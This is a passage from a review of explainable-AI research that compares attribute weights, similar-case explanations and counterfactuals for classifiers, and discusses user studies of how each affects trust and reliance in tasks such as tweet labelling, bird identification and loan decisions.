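Some of the examples in this debate don't meet Leake's condition about similar problems. One explanation that Dodge criticises describes Claire, a driver similar to the insurance customer, who had an accident the following year. Accidents depend partly on luck, so the customer learns very little from Claire's. House prices are more predictable, and Leake expects precedents to work better for them. Loan defaults often follow an illness or the loss of a job, so they seem more like accidents than like house prices.

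### Weighing the attributes of one case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), produces a list of influential attributes for any classifier. It makes many variations of a case by removing attributes at random, runs the classifier on each one and fits a linear model to the results. The fitted weights are those that minimise

the sum, over all variations, of closeness × (classifier's output − linear model's output)².

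Variations further from the original case have less influence, so the attribute weights describe the classifier's behaviour near that case. Limiting the number of attributes keeps the list short.

The refused applicant's four attributes allow only 16 variations, so the weights can be calculated by hand. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and each attribute removed halves the closeness (a simplification of LIME's formula), the weights are −0.81 for the missed payment, +0.19 for income, and +0.07 each for employment and home ownership. Income counts two thirds as much as a missed payment in the bank's own score but less than a quarter as much in these weights, because no combination of the other attributes can get the applicant approved while the missed payment remains.

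LIME's list can show evidence for and against a label. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, sneezing and a headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The list may still mislead if the classifier's behaviour near the case is too irregular for a linear model to capture.

Nugent and Cunningham had used a similar procedure 11 years earlier. They changed a case's attributes one at a time, fitted a linear model that gave more weight to closer variations, and used the results to decide which past case to show. A feature-based explanation and a similar-case explanation can therefore come from the same calculation.

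### The nearest case with a different label

A program can also search the archive for the most similar case with a different label, known as the nearest unlike neighbour. For the refused applicant, this might be an approved homeowner with sufficient income, a steady job and no missed payments.

*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) describes a program that judges an 80-kilogram man to be over the driving limit after he drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach. Learning that a man who took an hour and a half, but matched him in everything else, was under the limit helps him understand the result. Hearing about a woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach helps much less, because she differs from him in four ways and any of them could have mattered.

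Keane and Smyth count a neighbour as good if it differs in at most two attributes. They compared pairs of cases with different labels in 20 well-known datasets, and in nearly all of the datasets fewer than 1% of pairs were that close. In both credit datasets, about 99.9% of pairs differed in five or more attributes. These figures are a little too pessimistic, since Keane and Smyth counted even tiny differences in income, and each applicant needs only one good neighbour. But they report that such close pairs were still rare when they ignored differences of up to 1%.

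The program constructs an imaginary neighbour for the applicant. It first finds a pair of real past cases near the applicant's that have different labels but differ in only one or two attributes. It then copies those differences to the applicant's case and checks that the classifier's output changes.

Other programs search directly for the smallest change that would alter the label, as the 2017 paper on counterfactual explanations proposed. Warren, Smyth and Keane write in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand* that this method sometimes produces cases unlike any in the data.

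### Who can tell that the output is wrong

Viewers decide whether a film suggestion was good, but a loan classifier's prediction about whether someone will repay is right or wrong regardless of what the applicant or the loan officer thinks of the explanation. A wrong refusal may also go unnoticed, because an applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it.

A good explanation of a classifier sometimes has to lower trust in it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. Anyone who saw this would have good reason to distrust the classifier despite its high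 score.

Showing a similar case could easily have hidden the problem. The nearest training message might well have contained the same words and had the same label, which would have seemed to confirm the classification. The same could happen at a bank that has treated some group unfairly for years, since its archive would contain many similar refusals.

Ribeiro and colleagues also argue for explaining classifiers by citing evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept film recommendations. Their own example shows why that evidence doesn't transfer well, since greater acceptance of the message classifier would have been a bad result.

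### Past cases that the reader doesn't know

Zhang and Chen trace the idea of explaining recommendations by familiar items to a 1999 paper by Schafer and colleagues, but a classifier's training cases are usually unfamiliar to the person reading the explanation. Keane and Kenny say that explaining with neighbours works only if users have enough expertise to relate those neighbours to the case at hand. Nugent and Cunningham likewise say that novices may not see why a retrieved case is relevant because they lack the knowledge built into the similarity measure.

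Drink-driving cases, a common example in this research, are unusually easy to understand because most adults have some idea of how alcohol, body weight and food interact. Loan cases are harder, at least for applicants. An experienced loan officer may understand a past application as readily as a film fan recognises a title, so the same explanation could work for the officer and fail for the applicant. Leake conjectures that people who are better at reasoning from cases in a field will find such explanations more useful.

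Privacy is also a problem. Users can see their own viewing history without learning anything about other people, but a past loan application contains someone else's finances. Dodge warns that removing the name may not be enough, because details such as gender, birth date and location can together identify a person. Recommenders have the same problem when they explain a suggestion by what a user's friends clicked on, as Ge, Liu and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022).

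Counterfactual explanations and LIME's weights largely avoid both difficulties because they describe the applicant's own attributes. Naming a similar item is therefore the recommender format that transfers least well to classifiers.

### The other label as a foil

For a refused applicant, the foil is approval. With only two labels, whatever counts against one counts for the other, so the applicant's LIME weights can serve as a contrastive explanation as they are. The missed payment favours refusal over approval, and the other three attributes favour approval.

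This no longer works with three labels. Suppose the bank can also refer an application to a member of staff. LIME explains each label separately, so the applicant could get one list of reasons for "refuse" and another for "refer". If the missed payment counts equally towards both, it appears on both lists but doesn't explain why the bank refused the application instead of referring it. Subtracting one list from the other would remove it, just as attributes shared by two films drop out of the difference between their scores. But LIME also shortens each list separately, so the two lists may not cover the same attributes.

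### Errors that fall on someone else

The person who reads the explanation of a film suggestion is usually the one who watches the film. In the flu example, a doctor reads the explanation and a patient lives with the consequences. Likewise, an explanation that persuades a loan officer to accept a wrong refusal harms an applicant who may never see it. Explanations can also lead to wrong approvals. Ge and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations are especially open to misuse because they tell people exactly what to change, and an applicant could use one to hide that they are a bad risk.

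The contrast between film recommenders and loan classifiers does not hold for all recommenders and classifiers, however. Ge and colleagues give the example of job sites, where a recommender can discriminate by race or gender in the jobs it suggests. A recruiter who receives a ranked list of candidates is in much the same position as the loan officer. Spam filters are classifiers, but their users can usually recognise the mistakes and suffer most of the harm from them, so experiments with film recommenders are probably better evidence about spam filters than about loan decisions.

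## Experiments with attribute lists and similar cases in classifiers

Showing people which attributes a classifier relied on has not reliably made them trust it more. In a 2019 experiment, highlighted words never raised stated trust in a classifier and sometimes lowered it. Similar cases influence behaviour more strongly, but in a 2024 experiment people accepted wrong advice more often with similar cases than with no explanation. In other experiments, the format that did better varied, partly because only some researchers showed the correct label of each past case.

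### Highlighted words in a tweet filter

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to imagine running a company's social media accounts and to mark tweets as offensive or not. This task is closer to film recommendation than a loan decision is, because readers can judge a tweet directly, much as viewers can judge a film.

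Each participant first labelled 15 tweets alone. They then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets with a classifier's label beside each one. These were in fact the same tweets, so the researchers could see who changed their answers. Participants then completed a 19-item questionnaire about trust. The researchers recruited 327 people and received 286 valid responses, or about 32 for each of nine versions of the system.

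The nine versions combined three classifiers with three displays. The best classifier labelled 97% of tweets correctly and the middle one 76%. The worst was trained on reversed labels, so it was right only 3% of the time. One display showed the most influential words in colour, usually four of the 14 or 15 words in a tweet. Another coloured words at random, and a third showed only the classifier's label.

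To check the fidelity of the highlights, the researchers deleted all the other words and ran the classifiers again. The classifiers gave the same label as before for at least 97% of tweets when only the four most influential words were left, and for 72% to 77% when four random words were left. Guessing would have matched only about half.

The table shows the average trust that people reported.

| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
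|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Highlights did not raise stated trust in any of the classifiers. Both kinds of highlights lowered trust in the best classifier, only random highlights lowered it in the middle one, and neither kind made a difference for the worst.

The drop for the middle classifier is the firmer result. Papenmeier and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, which lowered their significance threshold to .05 ÷ 9, or about .006. A drop of 0.4 in groups of about 32 people passes that test. The drop of 0.3 for the best classifier gives a p-value of roughly .01 to .02, which doesn't. (The published means are rounded, so this estimate is approximate.)

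The classifier's accuracy affected trust much more than the highlights did. Without highlights, stated trust fell from 3.0 for the best classifier to 2.0 for the worst. Comparing trust across better and worse classifiers is roughly how Jacovi and colleagues propose to test for warranted trust.

The worst classifier always gave the opposite label to the best one, so it was just as predictable, and anyone who reversed its labels would have been right 97% of the time. Participants missed this and rated it as much less predictable, at about 2 compared with about 3 for the best classifier.

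### Why highlights might lower trust

Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as they do. The words that influence a classifier are only statistically associated with offensive tweets, so some of them seem like odd reasons. People who saw no highlights could judge the best classifier only by its labels, which were nearly all correct. The attribute lists at the Rijksmuseum may have had an effect similar to that of the highlights when, in 2008, some visitors concluded that the recommender had very little information about the paintings.

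If this is right, the fall in trust in the best classifier was unwarranted, because it was as accurate with highlights as without them. But odd reasons can also be a useful warning, as they were with the classifier that sorted religious messages by words such as "Posting".

Highlighting may also be a weak way to present attributes. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake review detection, participants strongly preferred explanations written in sentences to highlighted words and found them clearer and easier to follow. One called them "human-like and easy to digest". A recommender's list of shared attributes is usually a sentence too, so the tweet experiment may underestimate how well that format works. However, people may prefer an explanation without trusting the classifier more.

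Explanations can raise stated trust. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants marked arousals, which are brief disturbances in sleep recordings, by hand and with AI. Their average trust was 7.3 for AI without explanations and 8.8 for AI with them, while their confidence in their own manual scoring was 8.4. Several wrote that explanations helped them when they were unsure. But one participant who praised the system's output as "95% correctly marked" performed poorly with it, and the researchers concluded that this trust was misplaced.

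### Stated trust and changed answers

The tweet experiment also recorded people's behaviour, which did not match their questionnaire answers. The table shows how often people changed their label to match the best classifier's when they had the opportunity.

| Change of answer | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a wrong label to the classifier's right one | 32% | 19% | 26% |
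| From a right label to the classifier's wrong one | 36% | 17% | 6% |

The people who saw no highlights reported the most trust but were the least likely to adopt the classifier's errors. Highlighting the influential words increased correct changes by 6 percentage points and harmful ones by 30 points. Schemmer and colleagues' ratio for relative AI reliance rose slightly, while their ratio for relative self-reliance fell from about 0.94 to 0.64.

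The evidence for the harmful changes is limited because the classifier was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to follow a mistake. The gap almost disappeared with the middle classifier, which made three or four mistakes in every set of 15 tweets. People followed its mistakes 12% of the time when influential words were highlighted, 13% when random words were highlighted and 11% when there were no highlights.

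Papenmeier and colleagues base a possible explanation on a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people who weren't paying much attention agreed to a request more often if it came with a reason, even an empty one. Participants may have accepted labels in this inattentive way while sorting tweets, then thought more carefully about the system when they filled in the questionnaire. This is plausible, but Papenmeier and colleagues say their behavioural measure is ambiguous and varies a lot, so the explanation needs further testing.

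### Similar birds

The tweet experiment tested attributes alone. In 2024, Casolin and colleagues compared attributes, similar cases and a combination of the two. They asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. Participants first answered alone, then saw a classifier's suggestion and gave a final answer.

One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the photograph with the most influential areas highlighted. A third saw the two most similar photographs from the training data, without the names of the species, and a fourth saw the same kind of photographs with highlights.

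The classifier classified 7 of the 12 birds (58%) correctly. Casolin and colleagues chose this rate to match people's accuracy in their pilot studies, and told participants only that the classifier was about as accurate as an average person. Following it blindly would therefore not have been a good strategy for most people.

| Measure (mean) | Suggestion only | Highlights | Similar photos | Similar photos with highlights |
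|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy after advice | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Relative AI reliance | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Relative self-reliance | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

Advice improved accuracy in every group, but no explanation clearly improved it more than the suggestion alone did. The largest gain with an explanation was 7.3 points, for similar photographs, compared with 7.2 points for the suggestion alone. Similar photographs made people more willing to correct their mistakes than highlights alone did. Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw similar photographs and found, with 99% confidence, that relative AI reliance was between 0.3 and 32.9 points higher than with highlights alone.

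The drawback was lower relative self-reliance, meaning that people kept fewer of their right answers when the classifier's advice was wrong. People who saw similar photographs kept between 1.0 and 24.6 points fewer (95% confidence) than people who saw only the suggestion. They also kept fewer than people who saw highlights alone, but that difference was not significant. When the classifier was wrong, people gave up about 11% of their right answers with the suggestion alone and about 27% with similar photographs and highlights together.

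These ratios are imprecise because each person had few chances to show either kind of reliance. Someone who identifies 60% of birds correctly would, on average, give a correct first answer for about three of the five birds that the classifier got wrong. Casolin and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and chose their comparisons after collecting the data, though their statistical method allows for this.

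On average, each group did better than both the classifier and its own unaided answers, which is what Schemmer and colleagues require for appropriate reliance. But people who started out less accurate than the classifier improved without overtaking it. Those who started out at least as accurate improved only if they saw the suggestion without an explanation, and the evidence for that improvement was weak.

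### Why similar photographs can mislead

The second half of the experiment helps explain why people accepted the wrong advice. Casolin and colleagues hid the classifier's suggestion and asked participants to guess it from the explanation. When the classifier was wrong and both similar photographs showed the species it had chosen, participants shown photographs guessed its suggestion 33.6 percentage points more often than those shown highlights alone.

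Similar photographs therefore made the classifier's errors easier to predict but did not help people reject them. Suppose a classifier mistakes a young gull for another species. The training photographs it treats as most similar will probably show that other species, and they may well look like the young gull. Someone comparing the pictures sees how easily the two can be confused and may accept the wrong label.

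The quality of the photographs also mattered. When the classifier was right but only one of the two photographs showed the species it chose, people with photographs were 29.1 points worse at guessing its suggestion than people with highlights. Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that people can guess what a classifier suggested without understanding why.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews user studies and describes a similar pattern, in which explanations that showed examples or rules were persuasive and often increased reliance on a system's predictions, even incorrect ones.

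### Past cases that come with the correct answer

An earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), reached a much more favourable conclusion about similar cases. Half of the 26 participants used details such as age, occupation and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. The others read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

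Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases again, thinking aloud, with a classifier's advice and one of two types of explanation. For half the cases, the explanation showed how much each attribute or word counted for or against the prediction, and for the other half it showed the two most similar past cases. The classifier was right about 10 of the 16 cases.

| Accuracy (mean) | Alone | Advice with attribute weights | Advice with similar cases |
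|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Professions | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People who were shown similar cases did better than they had alone and better than the classifier. The improvement over working alone was significant for professions (p = .04) but not quite for incomes (p = .07). The researchers advise readers to pay more attention to the trends than to the p-values because the sample was small.

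The published counts also make it possible to calculate the two reliance ratios, which can then be set beside those from the bird experiment.

| Task | Relative AI reliance: attributes | Relative AI reliance: similar cases | Relative self-reliance: attributes | Relative self-reliance: similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Casolin and colleagues) | 33% | 49% | 84% | 79% |
| Incomes (Chen, Liao and colleagues) | 71% | 67% | 43% | 50% |
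| Professions (Chen, Liao and colleagues) | 72% | 58% | 41% | 75% |

Similar cases drew people towards the classifier's advice on birds, whether it was right or wrong, while attribute weights did so on incomes and professions. Each figure for incomes and professions comes from only 14 to 24 decisions, so the exact values mean little, but the results for both of these tasks point in the same direction.

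The most likely reason for the reversal is that Chen, Liao and colleagues gave participants more information. They showed each similar case with its correct label and the label the classifier had given it. If the classifier had been wrong about both past cases, participants could see that it was unreliable for cases of this kind. Casolin and colleagues left out all labels to keep the comparison fair, because attribute highlights do not contain that information.

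The counts support this explanation. Across both tasks, participants who were shown similar cases received wrong advice after a correct first answer 38 times. They kept their correct answer 13 times out of 15 when the classifier had mislabelled both cases, 4 times out of 10 when it had mislabelled one, and 7 times out of 13 when it had mislabelled neither. Participants could not have reached their overall accuracy just by copying the correct label of the most similar case, because that would have given 63% for incomes and 60% for professions.

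Participants' comments also suggest why attribute weights did not help. In the biographies, the highlights were on the text itself, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less" even when the coloured words were uninformative. Another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading. Similar cases appeared separately, so participants could form an opinion about the biography first.

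Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about trust. No group saw advice without an explanation, so some of the improvement could have come from the advice itself or from seeing each case a second time. Nearly three quarters of participants were experts in machine learning tools or had used them often, and thinking aloud may have made everyone more careful. Casolin and colleagues point out that participants often found the attribute weights easier to use but were more accurate with similar cases. A designer who asked them which format they liked might therefore have chosen the one they were less accurate with.

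### Similar loan applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested both formats on loan applications. They recruited 288 people online and split them into six groups of about 48. One group received no advice, one received advice without an explanation, and the others received advice with one of four explanations, including attribute weights and similar cases.

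After a practice session with feedback, each participant accepted or rejected eight applications and earned a small bonus for every correct decision. Participants knew that the classifier had classified 83% of its test cases correctly. But it was right on only five of the eight applications, because the researchers deliberately included more of its mistakes to see whether people would rely on it too much.

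Neither format clearly improved people's decisions. Attribute weights came closer, with a p-value of .035, but Cau and Spano had set a threshold of .01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Similar cases showed no sign of an effect. The classifier's stated confidence mattered far more than the explanations. When it was high, people's odds of following the advice were about 3.4 times as great as when it was low.

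People who were shown similar cases saw the three past applications closest to the current one, with the differing values highlighted. Each came with the classifier's prediction but not the real outcome, so participants couldn't tell whether the classifier had been wrong about similar applicants. Knowing this seems to have helped in the income and profession tasks.

Eleven people described the similar cases as easy to understand or a quick way to compare applications, and 11 said the cases lacked detail and were hard to trust fully. One person said the cases made the decision easy but was "not sure about their reliability". Ten people who saw attribute weights wanted to know where the weights came from. Cau and Spano did not measure stated trust, so these comments are the only evidence on it.

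Most participants also had little experience of approving loans, rating it at 1.8 out of 5 on average. A loan officer who has seen hundreds of applications might learn more from three similar ones, or might be more easily persuaded by them.

### Why the experiments disagree

Three other comparisons also had conflicting results. According to Casolin and colleagues, Wang and Yin (2021) found that explanations based on attributes helped people accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones, but similar cases did not. Humer and colleagues (2022), who used images, found instead that examples helped people identify wrong advice, while highlights had no significant effect. Du and colleagues (2022) tested both formats in a clinical setting and found no significant difference in how often people accepted recommendations.

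Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Readers can quickly see that two birds look alike, but they need longer to decide whether two people with different ages, jobs and working hours should earn similar amounts, because they have to judge which differences matter. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked people recruited online which explanations of a classifier they preferred. Participants preferred examples for images, sound and sensor data, but highlighted words for judging whether a text was positive or negative. Readers can understand a highlighted "terrible" at once, whereas they would have to read through a similar review. Casolin and colleagues add that the preference for examples depended on the examples being visibly similar.

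However, Jeyakumar and colleagues measured preference, and the bird experiment shows why preference could be a poor guide. A visibly similar example is easy to understand, but it also makes a wrong suggestion look right.

Combining the formats might help readers find the relevant resemblance. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird identification app found plain examples intuitive but uninformative. They preferred explanations that drew boxes around parts of the bird in their own photograph and matched those parts to typical ones for the species. This let them check whether the resemblance was relevant. One participant objected that "very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet". But in Casolin and colleagues' experiment, adding highlights to similar photographs didn't make people's reliance more appropriate, perhaps because the display was too crowded.

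Expertise can also help people judge when to trust a classifier, though not always. Cau and Spano describe a 2022 study by Wang and Yin in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. For users who knew something about the subject, showing each attribute's contribution was the most useful of four formats for understanding the model, noticing its uncertainty and deciding when to trust it. This makes sense, because a list of weights is useful only to someone who can tell whether they are reasonable.

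In the bird experiment, reliance differed between formats only among people who were already good at the task. With similar photographs, they accepted more correct advice than with highlights but kept fewer of their own right answers. The evidence for both differences was weak. People who can see a resemblance between two birds may be more easily persuaded by it. Less skilled people may accept or reject the suggestion without looking closely at the photographs.

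The number of possible answers may also matter. Casolin and colleagues note that when Schemmer and colleagues (2023) tested highlighted words in texts with two possible labels, people accepted more correct advice than without an explanation. Highlights on birds had no such effect. Evidence against one of two labels supports the other, but when there are many species, a highlighted wing may rule out some birds and still leave several others.

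### Explanations that don't match the advice

Most of these experiments varied whether the advice was right, but an explanation can be wrong too. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied both kinds of error with 136 people whose expertise in birds varied. Participants identified birds on their own and then saw a classifier's suggestion with either a written explanation or example photographs. Some explanations fitted the suggested species and others did not.

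According to Casolin and colleagues, examples that disagreed with the classifier's suggestion were especially deceptive in this experiment, perhaps because people used the match between them as a quick test of whether to trust the classifier. If a classifier correctly identifies a wren but shows sparrows as examples, someone who takes the mismatch as a sign of error would reject correct advice.

That test also fails in the opposite direction. Casolin and colleagues report that experts were more likely to be misled by examples that fitted a wrong suggestion. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, but reports that incorrect explanations reduced accuracy most among non-experts. If both accounts are right, experts and non-experts are vulnerable to different errors. An expert may recognise that photographs of sparrows are irrelevant to identifying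 a wren, but be convinced by photographs of a species that resembles a wren.

In this experiment, the classifier was much more accurate than many participants, so following it usually led to the right answer whatever the explanation showed. Casolin and colleagues tried to avoid this weakness in their own experiment. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, report results from the same task with the same number of people, so their article is probably a further analysis of the same data. They also report that people's preference for processing words or pictures affected their decisions with each format.

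Bad explanations may do harm even after people stop using a classifier. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes another experiment, in which people identified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate both while they had advice and when they later did the task alone. The effect on trust is less consistent. Even incorrect explanations increased trust in some studies, but nonsensical ones lowered it in others, as random highlights did for the middle tweet classifier.

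### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models as participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models adapted versions of five published experiments and checked whether the models ranked the explanations as people had. One of the experiments was the income task, in which people were most accurate with similar cases (71.1%), followed by no advice (61.1%) and attribute weights (60.6%).

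Kenny and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. All 14 models had positive scores on the income task, and the average was 0.67. But with three conditions and no ties, the only possible scores are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would get a positive score half the time.

Nine of the models scored 0.5, which means they swapped either the top two conditions or the bottom two, so the score doesn't show whether a model did best with similar cases. The human ranking is also uncertain, because the scores for no advice and attribute weights differ by only half a percentage point, much less than the margin of error. A model that swapped those two may have been just as accurate a stand-in for people. In the profession task, models were so accurate without advice that explanations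 could improve their accuracy only slightly.

The five experiments also included Herlocker and colleagues' film explanations from 2000, for which the average correlation was 0.76. Kenny and colleagues' work therefore covers both a recommender and a classifier, but it doesn't test whether trust transfers between them. The models rated how likely they were to watch a film in one task and predicted incomes in the other. All the human results came from the original experiments, so the new data are evidence about how well models imitate participants. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to supplement human studies and don't expect them to replace those studies.

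### Different formats with the same information

In some tasks, the choice of format makes little difference. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, tested a tool that recommends machine settings instead of assigning a label. They asked 213 people to soft-boil eggs in a virtual cooker by adjusting up to five of six settings, such as the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. People had five attempts at each egg, with feedback after each one.

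Everyone did some of the cooking with only the recommended settings. For the rest of the cooking, they also saw a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text explaining which settings to adjust and which to leave alone. With any of these explanations, people succeeded more often, needed fewer attempts and felt more confident. The three formats had similar effects.

But these formats presented nearly the same information, whereas a list of attribute weights shows what influenced the classifier and a similar loan application shows what happened to someone else. The people cooking eggs could also test the advice within moments and correct their mistakes, while a loan officer may have to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

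## Experiments with contrastive explanations in classifiers

Telling people what would have changed a classifier's output can raise their trust in it, but the gains are small or uncertain, and few experiments test whether the trust is deserved. In a 2022 experiment, people trusted explanations that included a contrast more than explanations that gave only causes, but they didn't understand the system any better. In a 2026 experiment, only contrasts that gave ranges of values increased people's reliance on a model compared with no explanation. Most of the explanations in these experiments are counterfactuals, which include a foil, the alternative outcome being compared with the actual one. Miller considers a foil essential, and a list of shared attributes doesn't include one.

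### The same attribute with and without a foil

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 volunteers to predict whether an app would classify a drinker as over or under the legal limit for driving. Participants saw the drinker's weight, gender, units of alcohol, time spent drinking and whether the stomach was full or empty. They guessed the app's output, then saw the correct answer with one of three texts. One group read only a description ("John was over the limit"), another read a cause (for example, John had drunk 5 units), and a third read a counterfactual (for example, John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5). Participants then predicted the app's output for new drinkers without any help.

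The causal and counterfactual explanations name the same attribute, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of the foil alone. People who had read counterfactual explanations predicted the app's output more accurately than those who had read only descriptions, but no more accurately than those who had read causal explanations. However, they gave higher ratings for trust and satisfaction than the causal group.

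The app used the same formula for blood alcohol in every group, so the extra trust didn't come from a better app. Trust also rose without any improvement in predictions. People may have liked the counterfactuals because they contained a second number, or because they made the boundary easier to imagine. The experiment did not include an unreliable version of the app, so it can't show whether people would have trusted that version less.

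Warren and colleagues also found that people understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more easily than explanations about amounts, such as weight. Explanations of loan decisions could therefore be harder to understand, since incomes and debts are amounts.

### Single values and ranges

A counterfactual usually gives one new value for an attribute. An applicant may learn that an income of 45,000 would have led to approval, but not whether 43,000 would have been enough. With a range, the applicant knows the outcome for at least the values inside it.

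In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues tested both versions on 252 people who imagined that a classifier had refused their loan applications. About half saw single values and the rest saw ranges. In one example, the single value was an income of $854 and the range was $412 to $1,013. The classifier was certain to approve any application whose values all fell within the ranges.

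Participants answered 12 questions about which changes would lead to approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which attribute of an approved application was closest to causing a refusal. People who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, against 5.46 for people who saw single values. Part of this gap came from the test's design, because the last type of question requires knowing where the boundaries are, and a single value doesn't show them. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 described judging applications by how close they seemed to the example.

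Participants who saw ranges also agreed more with the statement "I trust the decisions made by the algorithm" than those who saw single values. The choice between ranges and single values explained only about 5% of the variation in trust, compared with about 47% of the variation in test scores. There was no group without explanations, so ranges may have raised trust, or single values may have lowered it.

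In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) recruited 236 people online and compared four conditions: no explanation, attribute weights, single-value counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals. The model estimated Dutch house prices from ten attributes, such as living area and year of construction. Each counterfactual described changes to the house that would lower the estimate by €50,000.

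For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's estimate and their group's explanation, gave their own estimate, and then learned the true price. For the next 20, they guessed both the true price and the model's estimate. For the last 30, they chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it. Every error lowered a score that affected their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

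The table compares each kind of explanation with no explanation. The price errors are standardised, and a negative number means smaller errors. The figure for choosing the model is in log-odds.

| Explanation | Price errors, first 20 houses | Choosing the model, all attributes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute weights | −0.097 (p = .163) | not significant |
| Single values | −0.123 (p = .079) | not significant |
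| Intervals | −0.164 (p < .05) | +3.989 (p < .01) |

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior. But they also report that the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The price errors in the three groups were similar, and only the result for intervals was statistically significant.

The effect on reliance looks very large. The log-odds coefficient of 3.989 multiplies the odds of choosing the model by about 54, which would raise someone's chance of choosing it from 10% to about 86%. A coefficient this large may mean that many participants made the same choice nearly every time, because describing the differences between people then takes very large coefficients. The result is therefore better evidence that an effect exists than of its size.

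Relying on the model was often sensible, since people tended to make larger errors when they estimated for themselves. But the people who had seen intervals guessed the model's estimates no better than the others did, so there is no sign that they relied on it more because they could predict its estimates. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether the trust was warranted would require varying the model's accuracy.

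For half of the last 30 houses, the researchers hid three of the ten attributes. On those houses, the effect of intervals disappeared, and every group, including the one with no explanations, chose the model more than half the time. People who know they are missing information may defer to the model whether or not they have seen an explanation.

The experiment also gives only indirect evidence about classifiers, because its model predicts prices, not classes. Someone estimating the price of a house has little reason to ask why it isn't €50,000 lower, so a contrastive explanation might matter more to someone who has been refused a loan.

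### Explaining a model's mistakes

Another experiment with a model that predicts quantities used a more natural foil. Analysts at Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer, wanted to know why a sales forecast was badly wrong when most were good. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020) describes a program written to explain such errors.

They count an error as large if it exceeds Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where a quarter of all errors are below Q1 and three quarters are below Q3. If Q1 were €100,000 and Q3 were €300,000, the threshold would be €600,000. For each large error, the program takes the five most influential attributes according to LIME, tries many other values for them, and keeps the combinations that bring the forecast close enough to the actual sales. It then reports a typical range for each attribute in those combinations. In one example, a store had spent 18,161 on advertising,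 while the range for a reasonable forecast was 8,290 to 15,322.

The study had 75 participants, some from the company and some from the University of Amsterdam. All saw a chart comparing the model's forecasts with actual sales and learned that 4% of forecasts had large errors. Then 44 people saw explanations of individual forecasts and 31 did not.

| Statement | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
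| "I understand why the model makes large errors in predictions" | More agreement (χ² = 18.2, p < .0001) |
| "I trust this model" | No significant difference |
| The model's outputs are mostly reasonable | No significant difference |
| Support for using it as a forecasting tool | No significant difference |

The explanations therefore improved people's stated understanding but had no detectable effect on their trust, their confidence in the model's performance or their willingness to deploy it. With only 75 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. The gain in understanding may also be somewhat inflated, because people without explanations had to say whether they had enough information to tell why a forecast had failed, which could have reminded them that they didn't.

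People who saw the explanations correctly judged whether a forecast would have a large error 84.1% of the time, and 75.0% could say how to change the inputs to avoid one. But everyone answered the same three questions, and spotting errors in practice would be much harder. In the company's data, all five attributes fell outside their ranges for 48% of large errors, but also for 24% of reasonable forecasts. Out of 10,000 forecasts, that would be 192 of the 400 large errors and 2,304 of the 9,600 reasonable ones, so only about 8% of the forecasts with all five attributes out of range would have large errors.

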